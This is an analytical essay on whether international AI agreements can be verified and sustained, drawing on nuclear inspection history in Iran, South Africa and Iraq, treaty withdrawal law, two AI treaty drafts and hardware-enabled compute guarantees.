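Baker is more hopeful about AI than Daley. The strongest systems for checking nuclear treaties have had no known major failure, and they caught the few known attempts at serious violation. Earlier, weaker systems did fail, most notably when inspectors checked only the sites that governments had declared and missed secret ones. The Americans and Soviets told each other where their nuclear bases were, which Baker considers at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre. Baker argues that, with enough preparation,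 secrecy would be no harder to manage for AI than it was for nuclear weapons.

This record is better evidence of how well inspectors detect cheating while they have access than of how long they keep that access. Baker ranks New START among the strongest verification systems, but it stopped working because Russia shut it down. The comparison of locations also misses the main difficulty, which is that the most valuable secret in a data centre is what the chips are doing. Baker accepts this and makes the conclusion conditional on private and secure ways of inspecting chips, but engineers have not yet proved that these work against a state trying to defeat them.

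New START's limits could outlast its inspections partly because missile forces change slowly. Each side knew roughly what the other had in 2020, and new submarines and silos take years to build in view of satellites. A data centre can go up in months, and better algorithms can make an existing one more dangerous without any visible change. If inspectors had to leave, satellites would still show the building and its power lines, but after a few months the other side would have little idea what the chips inside were training.

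## Why lost controls and lapsed inspections are hard to restore

A government can stop selling chips or invite back inspectors it expelled, but neither step undoes what happened in between. Irreversibility is a matter of degree, measured by how much more money, time and political effort it takes to restore an arrangement than it would have taken to keep it.

A lapse can put chips, factories or trained models beyond control, and it can leave a gap in the record of what exists. It can also weaken political support for an arrangement, because trust fades, experienced staff leave and some people begin to profit from the lapse.

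### Chips already sold

Suppose the United States sold a rival one batch of AI chips equal to 10% of the world's AI compute and then allowed no further sales. It could not easily get the chips back, but the rest of the world would keep adding new ones. If world compute doubled every year, the batch's share of the total would fall to 5% after one year and 1.25% after three.

World compute is growing faster than that. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that world compute had doubled about every seven months since 2022. Ansari cites a six-month doubling time, but for the computation used in the largest training runs, not for the world's stock of chips. Epoch AI's other figures support its estimate. It put the world's stock in late 2025 at around 15 million H100 equivalents, and by its count Nvidia is making another 23 million in 2026, which would multiply the total by about 2.5 even without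 chips from Google, Amazon and others.

If compute doubles every d months, the batch's share after t months is 10% × 2^(−t/d).

| Time since the sale | Share if compute doubles every 12 months | Share if compute doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 10% | 10% |
| One year | 5% | 3.0% |
| Two years | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| Three years | 1.25% | 0.3% |

At the faster rate, the share falls below 1% in just under two years. That rate depends on heavy investment, which may not last. If compute doubled only once a year, the same fall would take more than three years.

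The loss fades only while the rival's other supplies stay under control. If smugglers also brought it 3% of each year's new compute, it would still have 3.2% of the world total after three years, nearly all of it from the smuggling, so small but steady smuggling soon matters more than one large sale. Waiting helps even less if the rival has a chip factory, because the factory adds to its stock every year and can increase its output. If an agreement froze every country's stock of chips, the batch would stay at 10% for as long as the freeze lasted.

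A rival becomes less competitive as its share of world compute shrinks, but the chips it has bought remain just as powerful. As algorithms improve, those chips can train more capable models than they could when they were sold. A country with a tiny share of world compute might therefore still be able to build a model that an agreement was meant to prevent.

### Models already released

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model without going through the company that made it. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA models with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Meta asked websites to take the files down, but many people already had copies, and programmers soon had the smallest version running on laptops.

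Investigators who recover 90% of a batch of smuggled chips undo about 90% of the loss, but deleting 99% of the copies of a model undoes almost none of it, because anyone can replace them from a single surviving copy. Copying costs very little. The weights of R1, which DeepSeek published in January 2025, take up about 700 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Users can also train away a released model's built-in refusals, and its developer cannot fix copies on other people's computers.

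A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can still reverse its decisions about who can use the model. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 in June 2026, the company was able to switch the model off for everyone and restore it 19 days later.

Released weights lose competitive value as better models appear. Serving a large model to many users takes many chips, so controlling compute can limit how widely people use a released model. But it does little to stop someone who needs the model for only one task, such as finding a way into a particular computer network. Defenders can prepare by fixing the weaknesses the model can find, which may greatly reduce the harm even though the model stays in circulation.

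### Continuity of knowledge

Inspectors rely on an unbroken record of what exists and where it has been, which they call continuity of knowledge. If they know what a state had at the start and can see everything it makes, moves or uses, they can calculate what it should have today. Cameras and tamper-evident seals maintain the record between visits.

Suppose inspectors use cameras to monitor a workshop that can make 100 centrifuge rotors a month. The rotor is the part of a centrifuge that spins uranium gas to concentrate the isotope used in reactors and bombs. If the cameras are off for a year, the owner could make and hide up to 1,200 rotors. Restoring the cameras would keep that number from growing but would not reduce it. Uranium is easier to check after a gap if the state presents it for inspection, because inspectors can weigh and sample it and compare the result with the last amount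 they verified.

### How the record on Iran broke

Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme and gave extra access to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran continued to comply at first, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). Iran began abandoning its commitments a year later.

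In February 2021 Iran ended the extra access. The cameras kept running, and although Iran held the recordings, the Agency could still have recovered the full record by collecting them. That June, an attack damaged a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts. Iran removed the cameras there and for months would not let inspectors replace them. Crisis Group quotes Rafael Grossi, the Agency's director general, warning that confidence in its continuity of knowledge "had been declining over time". The Jerusalem Post reports that in November 2021 he said Iran had broken an agreement to restore access to Karaj.

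By June 2022 the IAEA had concluded that too much data was missing for it ever to recover full continuity of knowledge about rotor production. It could still use the remaining recordings to check Iran's figures against everything else it knew.

Iran then announced that it would remove all the monitoring equipment installed under the deal. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reports that this included 27 cameras, and that about 40 others covered by Iran's ordinary inspection agreement would stay. The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"* reports that Grossi said the Agency had three or four weeks before it lost continuity of knowledge. Iran did not reverse its decision, and in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Grossi wrote that the Agency would not be able to restore its knowledge of Iran's centrifuges, rotors, heavy water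 and uranium ore concentrate.

The Agency could still inspect Iran's enriched uranium until June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The inspectors left for their own safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. Grossi reported that continuity of knowledge over the uranium had also been lost. He wrote that this "urgently needs to be addressed", but did not call it impossible to restore, probably because inspectors can measure uranium again and had checked some of it only days before the bombing.

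Several attempts to bring the inspectors back have failed. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) describes the attempts up to June 2026. The Agency's November report, available in Persian on the Iranian news site Tabnak, covers the later ones.

| Attempt | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2025: Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections | Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the Agency's board demanded regular reports on its uranium |
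| February 2026: American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva, with Grossi advising on verification | The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February |
| June 2026: Trump and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum that included diluting the uranium in Iran under the Agency's supervision | Trump declared the memorandum over three weeks later |
| September 2026: the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council | In November Iran was still refusing access |

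### What the Agency can no longer establish

As of November 2026, inspectors had visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant but none of the sites that matter most. The IAEA and the press coverage of its November report describe large gaps in what it knows:

- **Enriched uranium.** The Agency cannot give the amount, the level of enrichment or the location. Its last estimate, for 13 June 2025, was 9,874.9 kg in total. This included 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, which by the Agency's yardstick would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.
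- **Centrifuges.** It does not know how many Iran has or whether Iran is making more.
- **Banned activities.** It cannot confirm that Iran has stopped enriching uranium, as UN resolutions require.
- **A fourth enrichment plant.** It does not know exactly where this underground plant in Isfahan is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). Inspectors had planned their first visit for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began.

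The Agency therefore "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Tabnak points out that this does not prove Iran has diverted any. In February 2026, satellites showed regular traffic outside the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

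Iran blames the attacks for the lapse in inspections. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Agency's board that Iran would not accept being bombed while others demanded detailed information about its nuclear sites, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that on 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, said the Agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes. But Farrey (2026), speaking for the United States, Britain, France and Germany in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, said that no technical or safety problem now prevented inspectors from returning.

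Each side is partly right. The attacks caused the break in 2025, and Iran has reason to fear that inspections would help its enemies choose targets. But the Agency lost the earlier records because of decisions Iran made in 2021 and 2022, though only after the United States had left the deal. Bomb damage also cannot explain why Iran has closed so many sites. In the months before the June 2026 report, the Agency had no access to ten declared facilities outside Bushehr that the attacks had not damaged.

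Keeping the inspections going would have been cheap by comparison. The Agency put the cost of all its extra monitoring under the deal at €10.4 million a year.

### An unrecorded period in AI

No government yet has continuity of knowledge over AI that it could lose. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies to report their own training compute, with no independent technical check. American export controls provide no way to confirm who is using a chip after it is sold. A treaty would have to begin by counting chips that have changed hands for years without any common record.

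Suppose two countries overcame this and built a complete register, but a crisis then kept inspectors out for six months. When the inspectors returned, they could recount the registered chips and find any that were missing. But for chips that a country's own factories had made in the meantime, they would have only the factories' figures and whatever they could infer from deliveries of materials and memory chips.

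Past computations would be much harder to check. In six months, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations, some 60 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The chips would keep no trustworthy record of this, because tamper-resistant counters do not exist yet, and the resulting model would fit on a few drives. Inspectors could use electricity bills to set a rough upper limit on the site's past computing, but not to determine its purpose.

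A model is also easier to hide than centrifuge rotors. Rotors are useless until someone installs them in a building with a large supply of uranium gas, and inspectors have a chance of finding that building. A developer can move a finished model to any data centre with enough chips to run it.

A model hidden during a six-month lapse in inspections would be obsolete within a few years if other developers were free to train better ones, and the gap in the record would gradually matter less. But under an agreement to pause frontier AI, no legal model would overtake it, so the two countries would keep arguing about the gap for as long as the pause continued.

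### South Africa opens its books

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs. President F. W. de Klerk decided to give them up after taking office in 1989, and workers had dismantled them by the time the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. When inspectors arrived that November, they had to establish how much bomb-grade uranium a plant had made between 1978 and 1990 without outside inspection.

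South Africa gave the inspectors the plant's daily operating records. In their first calculations, some uranium appeared to be missing, and they spent months comparing the records with measurements of the remaining material and waste before they could explain the difference. De Klerk revealed the bombs in March 1993 and invited the inspectors to visit any site they had reason to see. By that autumn they had found no sign that South Africa's declaration was incomplete. But the inspectors could not remove every measurement error from 12 years of production, and officials had already destroyed the bomb designs. The Agency did not conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

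The inspectors succeeded because the plant's operators had kept good records for their own purposes and the government wanted outsiders to believe them. South Africa no longer faced Cuban troops in Angola or a Soviet-backed threat on its borders, had little left to hide, and wanted to end its isolation.

This case suggests that the Agency's judgement about Iran's centrifuges is less final than it sounds. Nobody can recreate the missing camera footage, but a future Iranian government could open its factories' accounts to inspectors and let them interview the staff. This would not restore continuity of knowledge, but it might in time give other governments enough confidence.

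Syria may become a similar case. It had left questions about its nuclear activities unanswered for 15 years. In *Syria*, Farrey (2026) praised the government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's for taking significant steps to help the Agency resolve them.

### Inspectors return to Iraq

UN weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years. In November 2002 the Security Council demanded their return while the United States prepared to invade. The first teams began work 19 days later. They could start so quickly because a new UN inspection body, set up in 1999, had spent the intervening years training people and studying satellite pictures.

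The inspectors learned a great deal about Iraq's current activities. In less than four months, the new body carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that had never been inspected before, and supervised the destruction of missiles that exceeded the permitted range. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, reported on 7 March 2003 that his teams had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

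The inspectors made much less progress in accounting for Iraq's past weapons. Iraq said it had destroyed its anthrax in 1991, but it had done so in secret and kept few records. Its officials dug up fragments of old bombs to support this account, but the fragments could not prove how much Iraq had destroyed. The United States treated the missing proof as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded on 20 March 2003. American investigators later found no stockpiles.

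A threat of war restored inspectors' access to Iraq within weeks, but it could not restore the missing records or convince the US government of the inspectors' findings. It also left the inspectors little time, because the army that had pressured Iraq into readmitting them could not stay deployed indefinitely.

The Iraqi case also shows that failed inspections can lead to stronger ones. Inspectors missed a secret nuclear programme there before the 1991 Gulf War, and Baker finds that this failure drove governments to strengthen nuclear inspections greatly. The Agency gained new powers to look for undeclared sites.

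### The United States rejoins the Paris Agreement

The United States formally left the Paris Agreement on climate change on 4 November 2020. President Biden signed the papers to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States was a member again by 19 February 2021, 107 days after leaving.

Rejoining the Paris Agreement was easy for the United States because the other members had stayed and the agreement required little of a returning member. Each country sets its own emissions target and can join 30 days after depositing a document. Biden did not need a Senate vote. The United States had also remained in the older climate convention underlying the agreement and had kept reporting its emissions every year, so its record had no gap.

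President Trump began withdrawing the United States from the Paris Agreement for a second time in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Because a president could rejoin without Congress, another could leave the same way. In April 2025 the United States missed the deadline for its annual emissions report for the first time, and in January 2026 Trump moved to leave the 1992 UN climate convention too. A future president would therefore find it harder to rejoin the agreement than Biden did.

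### Why Biden could not also revive the Iran deal

Biden also wanted to return to the Iran nuclear deal. Talks began in Vienna in April 2021, two months after the United States rejoined the Paris Agreement, but had stalled by the autumn of 2022. The two cases are useful to compare because the same president was trying to reverse decisions by the same predecessor.

The Paris Agreement had kept working without the United States, but the Iran deal was an exchange, and both sides had stopped providing what they owed. To restore it, the United States would have had to lift sanctions, and Iran would have had to give up uranium and centrifuges it had acquired since 2019. The uranium was the easier part, since Iran had shipped about 11 tonnes of uranium to Russia in 2015 and could have done so again. But its engineers had also learned to build and run much better centrifuges, and no treaty could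 undo that knowledge.

Iran asked for a guarantee that the United States would not leave the deal again under a later president. Biden could not give one, because he had no power to bind his successors. After the US withdrawal in 2018, Iran knew how easily a new president could break the deal, so the same terms were worth less to it than when it first signed.

A lapse also gives some people a reason to prolong it. Iranian companies with ties to the Revolutionary Guards profit from smuggling oil around the sanctions and would lose that business if the sanctions ended. Chinese chipmakers that have taken Nvidia's customers would not want Nvidia to win them back. If countries abandoned a limit on AI training and later wanted to restore it, companies might by then have spent billions of dollars on models above the limit. Those companies would lobby to keep their models, and companies in countries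 that had kept complying would want permission to catch up.

Staff are easier to replace than trust, but only if somebody pays them while they have little to do. The UN paid its staff through such a period before 2002, and the IAEA says it could resume work in Iran at short notice. The American export control bureau, by contrast, has lost many of the people who negotiated with allies. CoCom's successor is weak, which suggests that governments may never rebuild a strict arrangement once they have disbanded it.

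### Which losses last

The loss from chips already sold shrinks over time if the outflow stops and world compute keeps growing. A state can also rejoin an agreement quickly if the other members have kept it going.

A broken record of physical items is harder to repair, but it can sometimes be done. Much depends on whether the state kept its own records and wants to share them, which outsiders can do little to influence. De Klerk's government and Syria's new one both had something to gain from openness. Iraq opened its sites in 2002 only under threat, and it had destroyed the evidence it most needed. These few cases were chosen because someone regained access or membership, so we cannot infer from them how often a lapse ends well.

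Released model weights and practical know-how are the hardest things to bring back under control. People can copy both, and nobody can confirm that every copy is gone. Even a cooperative government could hand over only the copies it knew about. A model trained secretly during a gap in inspections poses the same problem, and inspectors may never learn it exists.

Trust falls somewhere in between. It can return, but usually after a change of government or the end of a threat, and diplomats cannot control when either happens. Parties to a strict AI agreement would have less time to wait for trust to return than parties to a loose one. Under a loose agreement, new chips and better models would make an old violation less important each year. If a freeze or a pause stopped that progress, a rival would keep whatever advantage it had gained during the lapse.

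## Whether treaty and hardware design can make agreements last

Since a lapsed AI agreement would be hard to restore, its drafters would want to keep governments from leaving. But a government may refuse to join an agreement it thinks it could not leave, or may join and later cheat when it would prefer to withdraw. If leaving is easy, however, the agreement may end the first time a member expects to gain by acting alone.

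### The price of an exit

Most treaties handle this problem with a withdrawal clause. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, calls such clauses pervasive. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains that they can attract members as well as lose them, because a state that joins knows it can leave if others do or if circumstances change. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, link long notice periods to wider participation, since no member can gain by leaving suddenly.

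The Paris Agreement's waiting periods delayed the United States' legal exit but did little to change its conduct. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the country would leave, but members could not give notice for the first three years and then had to wait another year. The withdrawal therefore took effect only on the day after the election that Trump lost, which left little time before Biden reversed it. But Trump had said on the day of his announcement that the United States would stop working towards its emissions target.

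A treaty can also have an end date. Barbara Koremenos has argued in other work that states prefer a fixed term when they cannot tell who will gain most from a treaty, because they can renegotiate once they know. In the 1960s the two superpowers wanted the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to last indefinitely, but countries such as Italy and West Germany were unwilling to give up nuclear weapons for ever without seeing how the bargain worked out. The negotiators settled on 25 years, and in 1995 the members made the treaty permanent.

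An escape clause is milder than withdrawal. It lets a member temporarily suspend some of its obligations, usually under stated conditions, while it stays in the treaty and remains bound by the rest. The conditions matter because an obligation that any member can suspend without notice or approval barely binds them.

### When a geopolitical shift counts in law

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets general rules for leaving treaties. China is a party, and the United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. Under Article 54, a state can leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If a treaty does not mention leaving, Article 56 says a party cannot withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and even then the party must give at least 12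 months' notice. Omitting a withdrawal clause therefore makes a treaty very hard to leave lawfully.

Article 62 deals with a fundamental change of circumstances. A state can use such a change as grounds for leaving only if all of these hold:

- The parties did not foresee the change.
- The earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent.
- The change radically transforms the extent of the obligations they still have to perform.
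- The state did not bring the change about by breaking its own obligations.

Courts have read this narrowly. Hungary tried to end a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube, partly because communism had since collapsed in both countries. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected that argument, ruling that the old political conditions were not closely enough tied to the treaty's purpose. A year later, however, the European Court of Justice accepted that the European Community could suspend trade concessions to Yugoslavia because the country had descended into war and was breaking apart.

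Finke thinks an outsider's realistic chance of overtaking an AI treaty's members would probably meet these conditions, but that seems doubtful. The treaty's negotiators would have thought about outsiders, so members could hardly claim later that the possibility was unforeseen. A court might also find that the members' obligations had not radically changed, because a cap on training would still require the same thing of them, even if obeying it had become more dangerous. A member would have an even weaker case if only its strength relative to another member had changed.

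No court could force a great power to stay in a treaty, so the law mainly affects how other states respond when one leaves. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, suspended the notice a day before it took effect, and announced in 2003 that it needed only one more day's notice to leave. Many governments still do not accept that it left lawfully. It built nuclear weapons and came under sanctions for doing so. The drafters of an AI treaty would do better to specify which changes in circumstances allow a member to leave than to rely on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

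### Two drafts for an AI treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to halt the development of AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, for decades if necessary. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), contains a full treaty text. Finke's July 2026 proposal describes how a looser limit might begin and end.

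| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Expected members | As many countries as possible, led by the United States and China | The NATO countries and China |
| Main limit | No training above 10^24 operations, and no research that advances general AI | A cap on training compute, which later rises in steps |
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible extension of two |
| Notice for withdrawal | 12 months | Four months |
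| Cost of leaving | The state gives up its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines | Mainly damage to its reputation |

Both drafts let a member withdraw over "extraordinary events", a phrase from older arms treaties. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, this right is of little use, because a state would have less freedom after leaving than as a member, when it could keep running existing AI models on monitored chips. During the year of notice, the departing state would have to help inspectors confirm that it could no longer build dangerous AI. It would also have to send its clusters and chipmaking machines to places the treaty's council approved, or destroy them. After leaving, it could still face what the draft calls protective actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes.

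Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond what they found in earlier withdrawal clauses. The terms might keep a small country that depends on imported chips in the agreement. It is difficult to see who would force the United States or China to hand over its data centres, and the departure of either would do more damage than that of any other member.

Finke borrows from the effort to protect the ozone layer. In 1985 governments signed a convention that committed them mainly to research, and two years later they agreed binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would set the limits first and the conditions for relaxing them later, because nobody can yet specify when AI would be safe enough. A new organisation would spend the five years drafting conditions that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The four months' notice is based on the fastest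 anyone has built a frontier data centre. This notice period is short compared with those in other treaties, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements Koremenos and Nau examined.

The drafts differ most in what happens when members disagree. Scher and colleagues require consensus on the council to weaken the treaty. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could keep the limits in place by refusing to change them. Under Finke's plan, the agreement expires unless the members accept the new conditions or extend it, so a government that wanted the limits to end could refuse every proposal until the deadline.

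The drafts also differ on how to handle improvements in algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, which would steadily weaken a cap on compute. Finke accepts this weakening, whereas Scher and colleagues would prohibit research on better algorithms. A ban would make the cap last longer, but governments would have to monitor thousands of scientists as well as data centers.

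### When an outsider catches up

Suppose a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and can house them in four months. Under Finke's terms, a member that detected this on the first day and gave notice of withdrawal at once would be free of the cap when the outsider's data centre opened. It would already have data centres, so it could start a larger run immediately. If it detected the project three months late, it would be free three months after the outsider was ready. In either case, other members would probably withdraw too, and one fairly modest project would have ended the limits for everyone.

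Scher and colleagues propose that the members stop the outsider. Members could cut off its chip supply and impose sanctions, then use sabotage or force if those failed. This might work against a small state without chip factories. Against a nuclear-armed state, or one with its own supply of chips, sanctions could be too slow and force too dangerous. A member that then wanted to compete would have to wait 12 months to leave the treaty, by which time the outsider's data centre would have been open for eight months, and it would leave without its chips. Its government would be more likely to break the treaty than to leave on those terms.

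An escape clause is a third option, and naval powers once used one in a similar situation. In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France agreed that no new battleship would exceed 35,000 tons. Japan had walked out of the talks, so the treaty included an escape clause in case a country outside it built larger ships. In 1938 Japan refused to say what it was building, and the three raised their limit to 45,000 tons. Japan was building ships of more than 60,000 tons. The parties stayed in the treaty and kept telling each other their building plans until war broke out the following year.

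An AI treaty could likewise raise its cap by a set amount once members established that an outsider had exceeded it, and inspections would continue. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, officials could adjust the thresholds, but the United States or China could block a change, and a crisis would be a bad time to negotiate one. An increase agreed in advance would avoid that negotiation. But it would also give a member that wanted looser limits a reason to secretly help an outsider exceed the cap, so the treaty would have to prohibit such help.

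### Chips that carry the rules

A treaty's text cannot physically stop a government from breaking it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose hardware that might, at least for a while. Their design works as follows:

1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip, or a small group of chips, in an enclosure with a second chip called a guarantee processor.
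2. The guarantee processor sees all the data and instructions that enter or leave the AI chip.
3. It signs statements about the work, such as that a training run stayed below a limit, without revealing the model.
4. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases the secret keys it uses for signing. It could also disable the AI chip permanently.
5. The guarantee processor needs new software at intervals, perhaps every three months, and blocks the AI chip if the owner does not install it.

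States could use these devices in two ways. In a verification-only agreement, governments use the devices to verify what the chips did, then decide how to respond to a violation. In a rule-enforcing agreement, the chips block prohibited work.

In the enforcing version that Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a few major states or blocs would each hold a cryptographic key, and the chips would accept new rules only if all of them had signed. A government that changed its mind could not remove the rules from its own chips unilaterally. It could start making chips without the device, but that would take time and give the others warning. Aarne and Petrie suggest dividing the supply chain so that no bloc could make advanced chips alone, but China is spending heavily to escape that kind of dependence.

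If every state had to sign each update, one state could demand concessions for its signature, and every chip would stop if the states could not agree before the current update expired. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let fewer signatures extend the existing rules. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly keep some of its chips on the old ones. If an extension took two signatures out of three, two states could join forces against the third. A fallback set of rules that always allowed small or previously approved computations would make a deadlock less harmful, but engineers do not yet know how to build one reliably.

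China would also have to trust the devices despite its suspicion of American-made chips. The two sides could design them together, or fit each device with two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock it whenever the processors' outputs differed. Inspectors would watch the factories and take random samples. If they tested one device in every thousand, and someone had altered a thousand devices, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one altered device, though they would still have to detect the alteration. No working prototype of the full design exists, and by the estimates Ansari uses, such devices would not be widespread before the early 2030s.

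### When breaking the agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to judge whether two powers would keep an agreement. Each can continue to cooperate, which is worth 1, or break the agreement first and start a race. Winning the race is worth W. Losing it is worth nothing, and neither is a catastrophe, which happens with probability p. If there is no catastrophe, the side that broke the agreement first wins with probability q. Cooperation is stable when

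W × (1 − p) × q < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, cooperation holds as long as the first side to cheat would have less than a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think verification could detect cheating fast enough to keep the cheater's chance of winning below that level.

| Assumptions | Chance of winning above which cheating pays |
|---|---|
| Main example | 74% |
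| Winning is worth 2 | 56% |
| Winning is worth 2, and the chance of catastrophe is 33% | 75% |
| Losing to the rival is worth 0.3 instead of nothing | 68% |
| Cooperation is worth 0.8 instead of 1 | 59% |

The last two rows extend the model to cases that Aarne and Petrie do not calculate. Aarne and Petrie accept that a government would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, and allowing for that makes cheating more attractive in the model. The final row represents a geopolitical change. If an alliance broke up or a rival gained ground, a state might value the agreement a fifth less than when it signed, and it might then be tempted by a chance of winning that had previously been too low. Monitoring that was adequate at signing could become inadequate even if the inspectors performed just as well.

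The inequality also implies that if a race is dangerous enough, even certain victory would not justify cheating. Aarne and Petrie put this threshold at p = 1/W, but their inequality gives p = 1 − 1/W. If winning is worth 1.5, the chance of catastrophe would have to exceed one-third rather than two-thirds, and if winning is worth 4, it would have to exceed three-quarters rather than one-quarter. A government that expected to gain a great deal from victory would therefore be much harder to deter than they suggest.

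### How a hidden flaw changes the odds

Aarne and Petrie conclude that chips which only report on compliance would probably make an agreement more stable than chips which enforce the rules, because any complex device may have a flaw that its designers missed.

If one side breaks a verification-only agreement, the other learns of it and can start its own prohibited work the same day, because nothing in its chips prevents that. If the cheat's head start gives it a 55% chance of winning, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.74, less than the 1 it gets from cooperating. If the chips themselves enforce the agreement, a state that secretly found a way around the rules could free its own chips while its rival's stayed locked. If it also held one of the keys, it could refuse to approve an update that would unlock its rival's chips. With an 85% chance of winning, cheating would be worth 1.15, more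 than cooperating.

Even if nobody has found a flaw, each government would have to consider that its rival might have found one, and it might therefore decline to put its most important computers under such rules.

Hardware that enforces an agreement has one advantage over hardware that only verifies compliance. When a verification-only agreement breaks down, every chip in the world becomes available for prohibited work at once, and the race that follows could be extremely fast. If a few hours of cheating could be decisive, a response after detection would come too late, and chips that blocked prohibited work would be safer. Aarne and Petrie do not find it plausible at present that cheating could be decisive so quickly. But their preference for verification depends on the victim of cheating having enough time to respond, and in Gan's model of a pause, the response window shrinks as compute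 grows.

### Computers held in other countries

Scher and colleagues mention a more physical way to hold members to a treaty, though their draft leaves it out. Members could place key AI data centres in third countries, where the other members could have them seized or destroyed if the owner withdrew. This needs no new kind of chip, and a government could not quickly bring its data centres home.

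The host would have to stay neutral for as long as the treaty lasted, and both powers would court or threaten it. The Nexperia dispute showed that a small country can suffer badly when it holds something both Washington and Beijing want. Neither power would send its military computing abroad, so the arrangement would cover only part of the computing it needed to. The threat of seizure might also fail to deter violations. Russia kept much of its foreign reserves in Western countries, and the risk of losing them did not stop it from invading Ukraine in 2022. Those countries then froze about $300 billion, which gave other governments reason to keep fewer assets within a rival's reach.

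Scher and colleagues also suggest switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's clusters. This is fairer than a switch that only Washington controls, but in a crisis each side would worry that the other might use its switch first. The switches would deter an attack only if a country could still retaliate after losing its own chips.

### Responding to small violations

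In Aarne and Petrie's model, any detected cheating ends the agreement. Real disputes usually start with something smaller, such as a late declaration or a refused visit. If a treaty provides no response except termination, members must either ignore the problem or end the treaty.

Under the steps Scher and colleagues set out, a member that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that fails, the council can order extra monitoring, make the member give up hardware or call for sanctions. Protective actions would normally follow only after these steps.

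Requiring the council's consensus to inspect a suspected site is the weak point. Since the United States and China would be the council's first members, either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues model their procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Even with that stronger rule, no member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Members of an AI treaty might be just as reluctant to accuse a powerful state openly, so they would probably use the smaller steps more often.

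Regular renegotiation could also keep grievances from building up. Scher and colleagues' treaty schedules a review conference every three years. That may be too slow for AI, since in Gan's main example two countries can no longer sustain a pause after about 19 months. More frequent talks would let members adjust the terms in small steps, which Powell's theory favours. But if the treaty expired whenever talks failed, members could threaten to let it collapse at each round, much as Washington and Beijing can now do with their trade truce each time it is due to end. Members could avoid this by keeping the old terms in force while they negotiated.

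### Sharing what AI produces

A state that is behind in AI has more reason to stay in an agreement that benefits it each year. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes deals in which leading states promise others a share of the future benefits of AI. It also points out that such promises would be hard to enforce later. This is another commitment problem, because by the time there was much to share, the leader might no longer need anyone's cooperation.

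Sealed hardware could help by letting the leader deliver part of the benefit in advance. Aarne and Petrie describe putting a copy of an advanced model on guarded chips in the other country. The recipient could use it privately but could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards, and the developer could not take it back. Foreign customers lacked this protection when the US order cut them off from Fable 5. But the copy would become outdated, and the recipient would again depend on a promise for the next model.

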